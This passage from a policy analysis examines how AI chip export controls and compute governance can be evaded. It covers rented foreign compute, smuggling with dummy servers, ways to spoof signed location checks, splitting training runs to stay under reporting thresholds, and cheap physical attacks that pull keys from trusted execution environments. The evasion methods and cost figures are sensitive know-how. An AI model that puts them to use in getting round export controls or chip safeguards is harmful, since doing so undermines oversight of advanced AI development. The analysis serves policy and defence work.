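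Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already provide more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for the restricted companies. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports monthly.

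Commerce now says its 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals. That position is hard to reconcile with the department's earlier advice, and a company that challenges the rule in court will probably point out the inconsistency.

The rule is weak in practice because it depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. A supplier has to ask about them, and a data centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. But a Chinese company could rent through a shell company with no visible Chinese owner, much as smugglers use shell companies to buy chips. A location check would not expose this, since the chip really is in Malaysia. The limit of 750 chips is under 1% of the 100,000 or more that frontier developers typically use, though a determined customer might try to split its work between many unrelated providers.

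### The cheapest route

Prosecutors have not described anyone in these cases opening a chip, forging a cryptographic signature or breaking into Nvidia's computers. The evaders needed money, false papers and people willing to lie. Company-1 spent more than twice the budget that RAND assigns to its most capable class of attacker, although it could resell the servers it bought. A ranking that infers skill from money would be badly wrong about such an attacker.

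This doesn't show that the chips would resist an attack in a laboratory. The smugglers had no location check or licence to defeat, so they had no reason to attack the hardware. The known cases are also only the ones that investigators found, and a good technical attack might be harder to spot than a warehouse full of fake servers. The record does show that the first attacker a mechanism will face is a motivated company that would rather deceive an inspector than modify a chip.

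Several cheap measures would help against that attacker. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by another Washington think tank, CSIS, proposes certified distributors, approved shipping firms and digital waybills. CNAS recommends that exporters and owners notify the government when controlled chips change hands. It also recommends more money for enforcement, because smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the annual enforcement budget is $55 million. A check that required a signed reply from each chip would defeat the dummy servers, because a replica has no working chip to sign with.

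Smugglers responded to inspections with dummy servers, which were cheap, and they are likely to keep choosing the least expensive method that works. This weakens the objection that better checks would simply push them towards technical attacks, much as encrypted tachographs led to gearbox simulators.

Buyers would pay something for a technical attack. Epoch lists two deals in which they paid roughly $10,000 and $27,000 per chip above the manufacturer's price. Suppose an attack that defeats a new check cost $10 million to develop and almost nothing to repeat. An operation with 80,000 chips, Epoch's rough count for the Super Micro case, would spend $125 per chip, while a dealer with 50 chips would spend $200,000 per chip. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and many of the sellers had only dozens of chips. Sellers that small could not afford to develop the attack,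 though they might buy a ready-made tool from someone else.

The objection therefore holds for the largest operations and for any attack that someone can package and sell, but it is weak for most small dealers. Even a large operator would first compare the attack with renting chips, which needs no modified hardware. If renting remains easy, stricter checks on smuggled chips may mostly send customers to foreign data centres.

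The attacker may also change once a diversion succeeds. Epoch notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. A broker who had to hide from inspectors in Southeast Asia can pass the chips to an owner in China who doesn't have to hide and has time to take them apart, perhaps with a state laboratory's help.

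## Checking where a chip is

Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case would fail a location check, but working chips are harder to detect when their owner wants to hide them.

### Timing a signed reply

The method needs a landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place. A single check has three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
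2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.

If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the distance d between the landmark and the chip satisfies

d ≤ v·t/2

The time is halved because the signal travels there and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because t also includes the time the chip spends signing and the time added by any detours in the signal's route.

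The number has to be random because an owner who could guess it might have the chip sign the answer in advance. The owner could then leave the answer on a cheap computer near the landmark and ship the chip somewhere else.

This method locates a chip only roughly, but export controls mainly need to know whether the chip is in a forbidden country. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so if a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hainan or on the mainland beyond it. Ruling out China is much harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. The reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond, leaving the chip hardly any time to sign it.

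GPS is far more precise, but an attacker can fake its signals for about $200, according to Brass and Aarne, who compared the options in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The signals may also fail to reach chips inside a data centre. Brass and Aarne advise against relying only on GPS, or on nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers, though they think these methods are probably secure enough against an owner who is very worried about getting caught.

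### What an owner can fake

An owner can delay a reply, but this increases the response time t and makes the chip look further away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that the area where the chip might be could then cover the whole globe, which would look suspicious. The owner can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be near Singapore, because the challenge still has to travel to Shenzhen and the signature has to travel back.

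Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could route the messages through proxies (intermediate computers that pass on traffic). Proxies would fool a system that infers location from internet addresses, but they don't work against a timed check. A proxy cannot sign the challenge itself, so it has to fetch the signature from the real chip, and the extra time makes the chip appear farther away.

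A private cable is a more effective way to fake a chip's location. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a regulator might assume that signals travel well below the speed of light in fibre. Suppose it allows 60 km for each millisecond of the round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds would then seem to come from within 600 km, but a chip on a direct line could be 1,000 km away. IAPS warns about this use of "dark fibre", spare optical cable that carries no other traffic. Regulators can prevent this by calculating with the speed of light in a vacuum, but fewer honest owners will then be able to prove that their chips are outside a restricted country.

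An owner who extracts a chip's private key can defeat the check by putting the key on an ordinary computer next to the landmark. That computer will answer every challenge quickly and correctly while the chip runs in Shenzhen, so the distance limit will apply to the computer rather than the chip. James Petrie, a co-author of the flexHEG proposal, told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip itself, according to Nvidia's documents, and is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it takes highly specialised tools.

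### How the check does against each attacker

The check works well against a careless owner. If the owner moved servers abroad without asking, the replies would reveal it. The owner might also install a firewall that blocks the landmark's messages, but a phone call could resolve that. GPS would probably be enough for this owner too. The main difficulty is false alarms. If a regulator tracked a million chips and 1% failed to respond in a given month because of repairs, storage or network faults, it would have 10,000 cases to investigate that had nothing to do with smuggling.

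A smuggler can disconnect the chips. The Super Micro servers allegedly went on to China after delivery, so they might never have responded to a landmark. Avellar (2026) acknowledges in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS report, that timed checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

A deadline for the first reply to a location check would help. If Company-1's servers had been required to answer within 60 days of delivery, officials could have seen that a large share never did. That would not have recovered the servers, but the manufacturer could have refused the next order from Company-1, which went on buying for two years. The check also needs a registry of each chip's buyer and approved location, so that officials know which chips should be answering. IAPS expects that timed checks combined with a registry would make large-scale spoofing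 impractical for most non-state attackers.

A motivated company may want its chips to keep replying so that its supplier keeps selling to it. Without the keys, it has to leave the chips where they are supposed to be. It could look for a firmware flaw that leaks keys, which might be a break-once attack, or one that lets a distant computer obtain signatures in the chip's name. If it finds neither, the check works, though the company can still rent chips abroad.

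A state with specialised laboratories may be able to extract keys, and IAPS does not claim that the method would stop highly advanced attackers. Each chip has its own key, so the state would have to repeat the work for every chip unless it found a shared flaw or stole the keys from the manufacturer. But a state with smuggled chips on its territory may have no reason to extract their keys, because the chips will work as well as before even if they ignore location checks.

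Extracting keys becomes worthwhile for the state when it would lose something if its chips stopped responding to location checks. The supplier might cut off the broker who obtained the chips, or the state might have promised in a treaty to keep them responding. The state would have the strongest reason to extract keys if a chip shut down after missing a check. A harsher penalty for missed checks therefore makes the check more useful against smugglers, but it also gives the state more reason to attack the check.

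### Inspections and sworn declarations

Officials can also inspect the site or ask the owner to swear that the chips are still there. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Staff are also scarce, and Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reports that the United States has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

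A video inspection costs less than one on site, but the owner has more control over what the inspector sees and could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. An inspector on site could also have the machines sign a challenge. Avellar suggests starting with timed checks and inspecting by video or on site if something looks wrong. Accredited private auditors could do some of this work, although no accreditation system exists yet.

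A sworn declaration has no technical defence against lying. It relies on the signer's honesty and fear of prosecution, so its value depends almost entirely on who signs. A large American cloud company has more to fear from lying than a shell company that will vanish after one shipment, because only the cloud company has assets that a court can seize and employees who might talk.

| Attacker | Timed signed reply | On-site inspection | Sworn declaration |
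|---|---|---|---|
| Careless owner | Works, with false alarms | Works, at a high cost per visit | As accurate as the owner's records |
| Smuggler who disconnects | Raises an alarm but leaves the chips working | Finds missing chips if inspectors test for dummies | Nearly worthless |
| Company that spoofs | Works while the keys stay secret | Works if visits are unannounced and thorough | Deters only a firm with much to lose |
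| State that extracts keys | Fails for each chip whose key it has | Fails wherever the state refuses entry | Worthless |

### What the cost estimates buy

IAPS concluded in 2024 that a software-only system for checking where chips are was feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Such a system would discourage most owners from trying to cheat, but IAPS expected that moderately or highly advanced attackers would be able to manipulate the results.

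The figure also seems to assume a small network. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS has estimated elsewhere that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for only ten servers over four years. But a few landmark servers near restricted countries might be enough to catch smuggling, and operators could rent servers instead of installing them. A demonstration with H100s, for example, used Google's cloud servers. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

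Avellar's 2026 report covers methods that officials or companies could put in place within about a year. A method only has to make evasion more expensive, not impossible. According to the news site Infobae, which cites *MIT Technology Review*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were the cheapest option. The magazine also considers them harder to evade than inspections or declarations. That is plausible for smugglers and companies, but an inspector who can open the server and test the chip may do better against an owner who has copied the chip's key.

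### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips have not gone to restricted countries. Its sponsors said the technology already existed. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), former congressional staffers told the news outlet Semafor that Nvidia had disagreed that year. The company reportedly told staff that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that owners could easily spoof the result anyway.

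In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in private technical discussions that they could do it, but had never put this in writing. Infobae notes that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

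There is now little reason to doubt that engineers can build a basic location check. Foster's account would be thin evidence on its own, but AI Frontiers reported as early as May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system to send limited data about a chip's location. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, thought the necessary update would not be much work.

How easily an owner could spoof a chip's location depends on the method and the owner. GPS and internet addresses are easy to spoof. Timed, signed replies are easy to spoof only for an owner who can extract a key or find a serious flaw, and few of the known smugglers appear able to do either. "Potentially infeasible" could refer to the engineering of location checks or to their security, and the answer is different for each.

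The two sides also have different evaders in mind. Hoefer expects the rules to burden honest firms while sophisticated networks continue to hide the real users of chips. Supporters mostly describe smugglers who would smuggle less if they were more likely to be caught. AI Frontiers concedes that a motivated attacker might still target the key, but values the check as an early warning. Hoefer's best argument, which does not depend on spoofing, is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

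Nvidia has also argued that tracking would create new openings for hackers, an objection that concerns a different attacker from the smuggler.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own product has since weakened the engineering objection. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States, known as "neoclouds" because they specialise in renting out AI computing, to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it had introduced the year before. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery.

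The customer installs a program on its servers that collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program's source code is public. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool supports three generations of chips but offers cryptographic attestation only on the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 belongs to the oldest generation, Hopper. An owner who altered the program might therefore find it easier to send false data about an H100 than about a newer chip.

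EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses communication delays and data from the server. Nvidia has not explained when the requirement takes effect or how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply.

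This approach suits a customer that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Such a rule might have covered Megaspeed, and its missing chips could have been discovered sooner. A distributor that resells servers without switching them on is not a neocloud and has nothing to install. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

### What Congress is about to decide

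The most detailed recent text of the Chip Security Act is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June for the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. Exporters could then verify a chip's location through on-site audits, declarations, timed replies to a trusted landmark, or another method that the department accepts.

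The amendment accepts declarations only from American-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries and other organisations that the department judges reliable. The American companies must also show that they keep continuous control of the chips. These limits make a weak method safer by excluding those most likely to cheat. The department could also require different methods for different regions and companies. It would need to use that power, because exporters could otherwise choose the method that was easiest to fool.

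*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents audits as the option for data centres with no outside network connection. Such sites can have good security reasons for staying offline, but a smuggler could claim the same.

The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or any physical change to the chip. A chip that failed its check would therefore keep working, and it would be up to investigators to respond. Foster plans a separate licensing bill that would go further. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the act to require ten more government employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

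The act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained it, and Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version. Her sources said the text had changed little. Congress still had to publish and pass the final bill, and it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

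Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would first recommend methods that are "technically feasible, cost-effective" and able to detect smuggling. It would not have to estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat those methods on a large scale until a later assessment, due within two years of enactment, and the first rule would be in force by then.

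## Splitting a training run across sites

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia without revealing which other chips it is working with. Most rules on training assume that the chips behind a large model sit together in one conspicuous building. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) based proposals for new AI institutions on the "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" that frontier development needs, and conceded that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for them. Since then, the models that developers train on widely separated chips connected over the internet have become much larger.

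### Rules that assume a single cluster

One of the two kinds of legal threshold, the model threshold, applies to the total number of operations used to train a model, wherever the chips were. Examples are the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the threshold of 10²⁶ in SB 53, a 2025 California law.

A cluster threshold applies to the computing power in one place. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough internal links. Ansari puts the minimum link speed at 100 Gbit/s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 300 Gbit/s, citing the order and a rule proposed to implement it. The most restrictive proposal Rahman found, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require owners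 to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

Splitting a training run across sites doesn't bring it under a model threshold, because the operations at every site count towards the total. But it does make the run harder to notice. A frontier data centre is too big and uses too much power to hide, so a regulator who doubts a developer's figures knows which building to ask about. If the run is spread across many small sites, the regulator may not know which ones to ask about.

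Networking limits would stop owners from assembling a large cluster. In RAND's version, called Fixed Set, a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips, known as a pod. Its links to everything else would be slow. An owner could use each pod for ordinary work but couldn't join hundreds of them into a frontier cluster. The H100 already has fast links within a pod, but no existing chip enforces a speed limit on links outside it. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative, and limits on cluster size enforced from outside the chip as near-term. One proposal, which grew out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, would set the bandwidth limit at 1 GB/s.

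### How low-communication training works

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own batch of data. After every step, the groups average their results so that all copies stay identical. This requires very fast links. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, produces an update of 200 GB. Sending it over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes

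200 × 8 / 1 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

If each step takes 40 seconds of computing, the chips sit idle about 98% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over the internet would take 5,000 years.

Low-communication training makes these exchanges rare. The best-known method is DiLoCo, published in 2023, and most later versions follow the same steps:

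1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference, Δ, is its update.
4. The sites exchange their updates and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting weights, θ_new = θ − α × average(Δ), where α controls the size of the change. The next round begins from θ_new.

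With 30 local steps of 40 seconds each, a site computes for 20 minutes between exchanges and is busy 43% of the time. With 500 local steps, it is busy 93% of the time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart as they learn from different data, and the average of two good models can be worse than either.

Compression reduces the waiting further. In one recent method, a site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It saves the remainder and adds it to the next update. This shrinks the 200 GB to about 2.7 GB, which takes 22 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s. The full exchange takes longer because each site also has to receive every other site's update.

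### What developers have trained this way

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers or paid participants contribute chips and no central body is in charge. A regulator can order the coordinator of a distributed run to stop, but a fully decentralised run would have nobody in charge to receive that order. As of mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised system.

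INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was an early success in splitting training across sites. It was trained on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites, which alternated between computing for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for 8.3 minutes.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published multi-site run by total computation, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and an average of 17 participants contributed to each round. They computed for 20 minutes and exchanged updates in 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. A validator chose which updates to include. The participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, so authorities could probably have interrupted even this open run by ordering Cloudflare to cut it off.

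The table compares these runs with frontier models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), and the figures for INTELLECT-1 and Orion-100B are calculated from that rate. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures are Epoch AI's estimates, as Rahman reports them.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
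| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 82% |
| GPT-4 | Not public | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Not public |
| GPT-5 | Not public | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Not public |

Training Covenant-72B took about 1/20 of the computation that would trigger the EU's threshold, and about 1/140 of the computation estimated for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests.

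The 94.5% figure accounts only for idle time. It doesn't show how much less the model learned per operation than it would have in one cluster, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons with centrally trained models are not fully controlled. Early experiments don't settle this either. A commenter in the forum discussion *Intellect 1 release the first globally trained 10b parameter* points out that the single-cluster run in one DiLoCo experiment ended too soon for a useful comparison, since the eight-cluster run had barely started to improve after the same amount of computation.

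The reported connection speeds are also puzzling. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. With their compression, one update is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take more than two minutes, twice as long as the whole exchange reportedly took. The links were probably faster than stated, and the figures would roughly fit if they were in megabytes instead of megabits. If so, the run is weaker evidence than it seems that household broadband is enough.

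Orion-100B is bigger than Covenant-72B but barely trained. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, the company's own account, describes a two-day trial that split the model's layers between single chips in five American data centres. Participants therefore don't need enough memory for the whole model, as they do with Covenant-72B. Orion trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, or roughly 53% including pauses to exchange weights. The claim that it is the largest such model is open to dispute, because 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* describes a 107-billion-parameter demonstration from June 2025.

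### Splitting a run between cloud providers

Instead of owning the sites, a developer could rent from several cloud providers and keep its use of each below the level that the provider must report. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and Ansari compares it to breaking up payments to avoid money-laundering checks.

Ansari cites a RAND example based on BLOOM, an open model from 2022 whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, a developer could disguise that training as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. The arithmetic is correct, but the example, as Ansari reports it, leaves out how to combine the runs into one model. Fifty-eight unconnected runs would produce 58 poorly trained models, so the developer would have to keep combining the runs' updates to get one BLOOM.

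BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, so even a compressed update would be nearly 5 GB. If each site downloaded the other 57 updates, it would receive about 274 GB per round, which would take 37 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Each site would also need enough memory for the whole model, or a way to split the model further. No one has shown that this method works well with as many as 58 copies. Covenant-72B combined at most 20 copies per round, and Rahman's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16.

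The sites also have to communicate regularly, and investigators could detect that traffic. But each provider sees only its own customer's traffic, and Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information. The American remote access rule of November 2026 already treats linked data centres as one, but this helps only if the supplier knows they are linked.

### What it would cost to evade the rules

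Rahman models a well-funded developer that keeps every site below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s and connects them at 100 Mbit/s. Nobody has tried this at the relevant scales. The model predicts that the developer could reach 10²⁴ operations with $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion. At 10²⁵, splitting the run costs about three times as much as using one cluster.

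These figures depend on how long the run can last. A very long run is pointless if a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest worthwhile run, in years:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is 1 / (0.32 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. For a treaty that slowed all three, Rahman assumes rates that make T 1 / (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03), or about two years. The cost estimates use the two-year limit. A developer with four and a half months would need at least five times as much hardware for the same number of operations. A strict treaty would therefore make evasion cheaper by giving the evader more time, though investigators would also have longer to find the sites.

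The most expensive run would also produce a disappointing model. Memory at each site limits the model's size, so the developer would have to train a fairly small model on far more data than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would be equivalent to only about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations of well-planned training in a single cluster, the same as the estimate for GPT-4, from 2023. Such estimates may be too low for models trained somewhat longer than is efficient, which developers often do deliberately to make a model cheaper to run. But this run would use about fifty times the efficient amount of data. Rahman's conclusion that split training could match current frontier models is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

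The model's predictions for large runs are also uncertain. Its main efficiency estimates come from experiments on models with up to 16 billion parameters, and Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times larger. The prediction for 10²⁴ operations is much less uncertain, because training Covenant-72B already took about half that many.

### Verdicts by attacker

A careless developer won't adopt a difficult training method to avoid filing a report, but it might split a run across sites for ordinary reasons and fail to report it because no single site reaches the reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. A rule that counts all the computation used to train a model would cover such runs. Fixed Set would also work against a careless developer, which would reach the limit and ask for a larger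 pod.

Whether a motivated company would split a training run to avoid a rule depends on the rule. SB 53 mainly requires transparency and incident reports, and its fines go up to $1 million. No sensible company would spend $3.8 billion to avoid that. The EU's safety tests are a closer call at $31 million, but a company selling the model in Europe would still have to explain where it came from. A ban gives the company a much stronger motive to split the run.

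Using more sites also makes secrecy harder. The company has to buy chips without attracting attention, hire people who can make an unusual training method work, and employ staff to install and repair machines in many places. Any of these workers could report the company, so Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state evaders. They are probably less useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴, because a run of that size needs very few sites and a small team could keep it secret.

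Both the company and a state could get around Fixed Set at 1 GB/s without tampering with a chip, because even the uncompressed 200 GB update would take only 200 seconds to send. The limit would have to be far lower to block the communication that DiLoCo needs, although Rahman writes that Fixed Set would block it directly. In Rahman's model, the cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations rises from $31 million at 100 Mbit/s to $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. A limit of 30 Mbit/s would badly inconvenience honest owners, who would need about 15 hours to copy a 200 GB model onto a machine. Fixed Set would still restrict the size of each pod, and so the memory available for each copy of the model.

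Regulating memory may work better than regulating networking. Rahman proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This rule would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half and require about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

A state that owns several data centres can split a run most easily. It can connect them with its own fibre, assign staff who are used to keeping secrets, and exempt itself from its domestic reporting rules. Its sites can also be far larger than 16 H100s, which avoids most of the losses in Rahman's model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a single 10-gigawatt run, which Rahman describes as spread over 23 large data centres and 4,800 km of cable. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method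 for training across distant data centres that also tolerates hardware failures better.

Satellites could spot buildings of that size but could not show whether they were being used to train the same model. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as weak against states, and chip registries with location checks and short-notice inspections as moderately effective. A limit on each cluster therefore does little against a state unless someone also counts the state's chips.

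### Whether splitting ends compute governance

Some developers of these methods want to remove the bottleneck that governance relies on. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* argues that networks of smaller actors could train capable models if the work can be split into parts that suit consumer hardware. Pluralis, a start-up, has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer chips. Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who considers AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks nobody could govern it without controlling computers in general.

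Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication training lets developers spread their chips across sites but doesn't reduce the number they need. If anything, they need more, because splitting a run makes it less efficient. Large companies can also adopt any improvement, so they are likely to stay ahead. Export controls and chip registries therefore remain useful, and a registry might work better against a split run than against a single cluster, since the evader has more chips to account for.

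The reply is convincing for frontier models, but less convincing for rules meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. Many small companies could afford the $1.6 million that Rahman gives for 10²⁴ operations, and a registry of new chips would miss those already sold. Newer methods can also combine different kinds of chips, so an evader could add old, unregistered hardware to a run.

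Changes in training also favour splitting. Rahman models pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy phase. Later phases are easier to spread across sites, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on the results of its attempts at tasks. As developers devote more of their computation to these phases, the efficiency penalty that now discourages splitting should shrink, but developers will still need the chips.

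## What physical access to a chip changes

Splitting a training run doesn't require altering the chips. But an owner can also open the server and tamper with the hardware, which an attacker with only network access cannot do. Engineers have three kinds of protection against tampering.

- Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to interfere with, for example because its maker has set the circuits in hard resin.
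- Tamper-evident hardware shows traces of interference. A numbered seal across the lid of a server is a simple version.
- Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and reacts, usually by erasing its keys. Some designs would destroy the chip.

Seals are the cheapest option, but they work only if someone inspects them. A tamper response needs no inspector, though a false alarm from its sensor could ruin an honest owner's accelerator.

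### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | Skill and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a memory bus | Watches or alters the data passing between a processor and its memory | A computer hobbyist with second-hand parts |
| Disturbing the voltage | Upsets the power supply so that the chip makes a mistake, such as accepting unsigned firmware | An electronics specialist with tools sold commercially |
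| Measuring power use | Infers a secret key from small changes in power while the chip uses it | A specialist in cryptography and measurement, with tools sold commercially |
| Editing the circuit | Opens the chip and changes its microscopic connections | A team in a laboratory that normally looks for faults in semiconductors |

According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on a chip's startup check of its firmware is to disturb the voltage. Designers can make the chip repeat the check and compare the results. They can also disguise the chip's power use, but Ansari notes from experience with smart cards that this takes chip area, power and design effort. A laboratory that can edit circuits may be able to remove these defences.

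### Cheap attacks on server processors

A server's memory modules plug into the motherboard, where anyone who opens the case can reach them. A trusted execution environment therefore encrypts data before it leaves the processor. Intel's older version for personal computers did this thoroughly but covered at most 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel adopted a weaker method in which the same data, stored in the same place, always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can't read the values directly but can notice repeats and match them to known data.

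Companies that relied on these environments often argued that physical attacks required a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Earlier research put the cost of intercepting a memory bus at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that a hobbyist could build for under $1,000. The attack, first published in October 2025, was the third of its kind in about a month.

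| Attack | Target | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected program on an AMD server |

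In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham used their circuit board to change the signals between processor and memory. This let them read and write data that Intel's protection should have kept out of reach. According to the university, the attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace, so a data centre's maintenance staff could carry out the attack.

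A team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks that use devices to read signals without altering them. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted the key behind attestation for SGX, the Intel feature that protects individual programs. TEE.fail did the same on newer machines and also defeated TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The Intel computer had all its security updates when its key was extracted.

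TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the owner of a server already has but a thief with a few minutes in somebody else's data centre would struggle to get. The low prices cover only parts, not the researchers' time, which was probably the larger expense. Later attackers can save much of that time because the results are public.

### What TEE.fail means for Nvidia's chips

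In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) therefore oversimplifies Nvidia's case when it treats the attack as a defeat for Intel, AMD and Nvidia alike.

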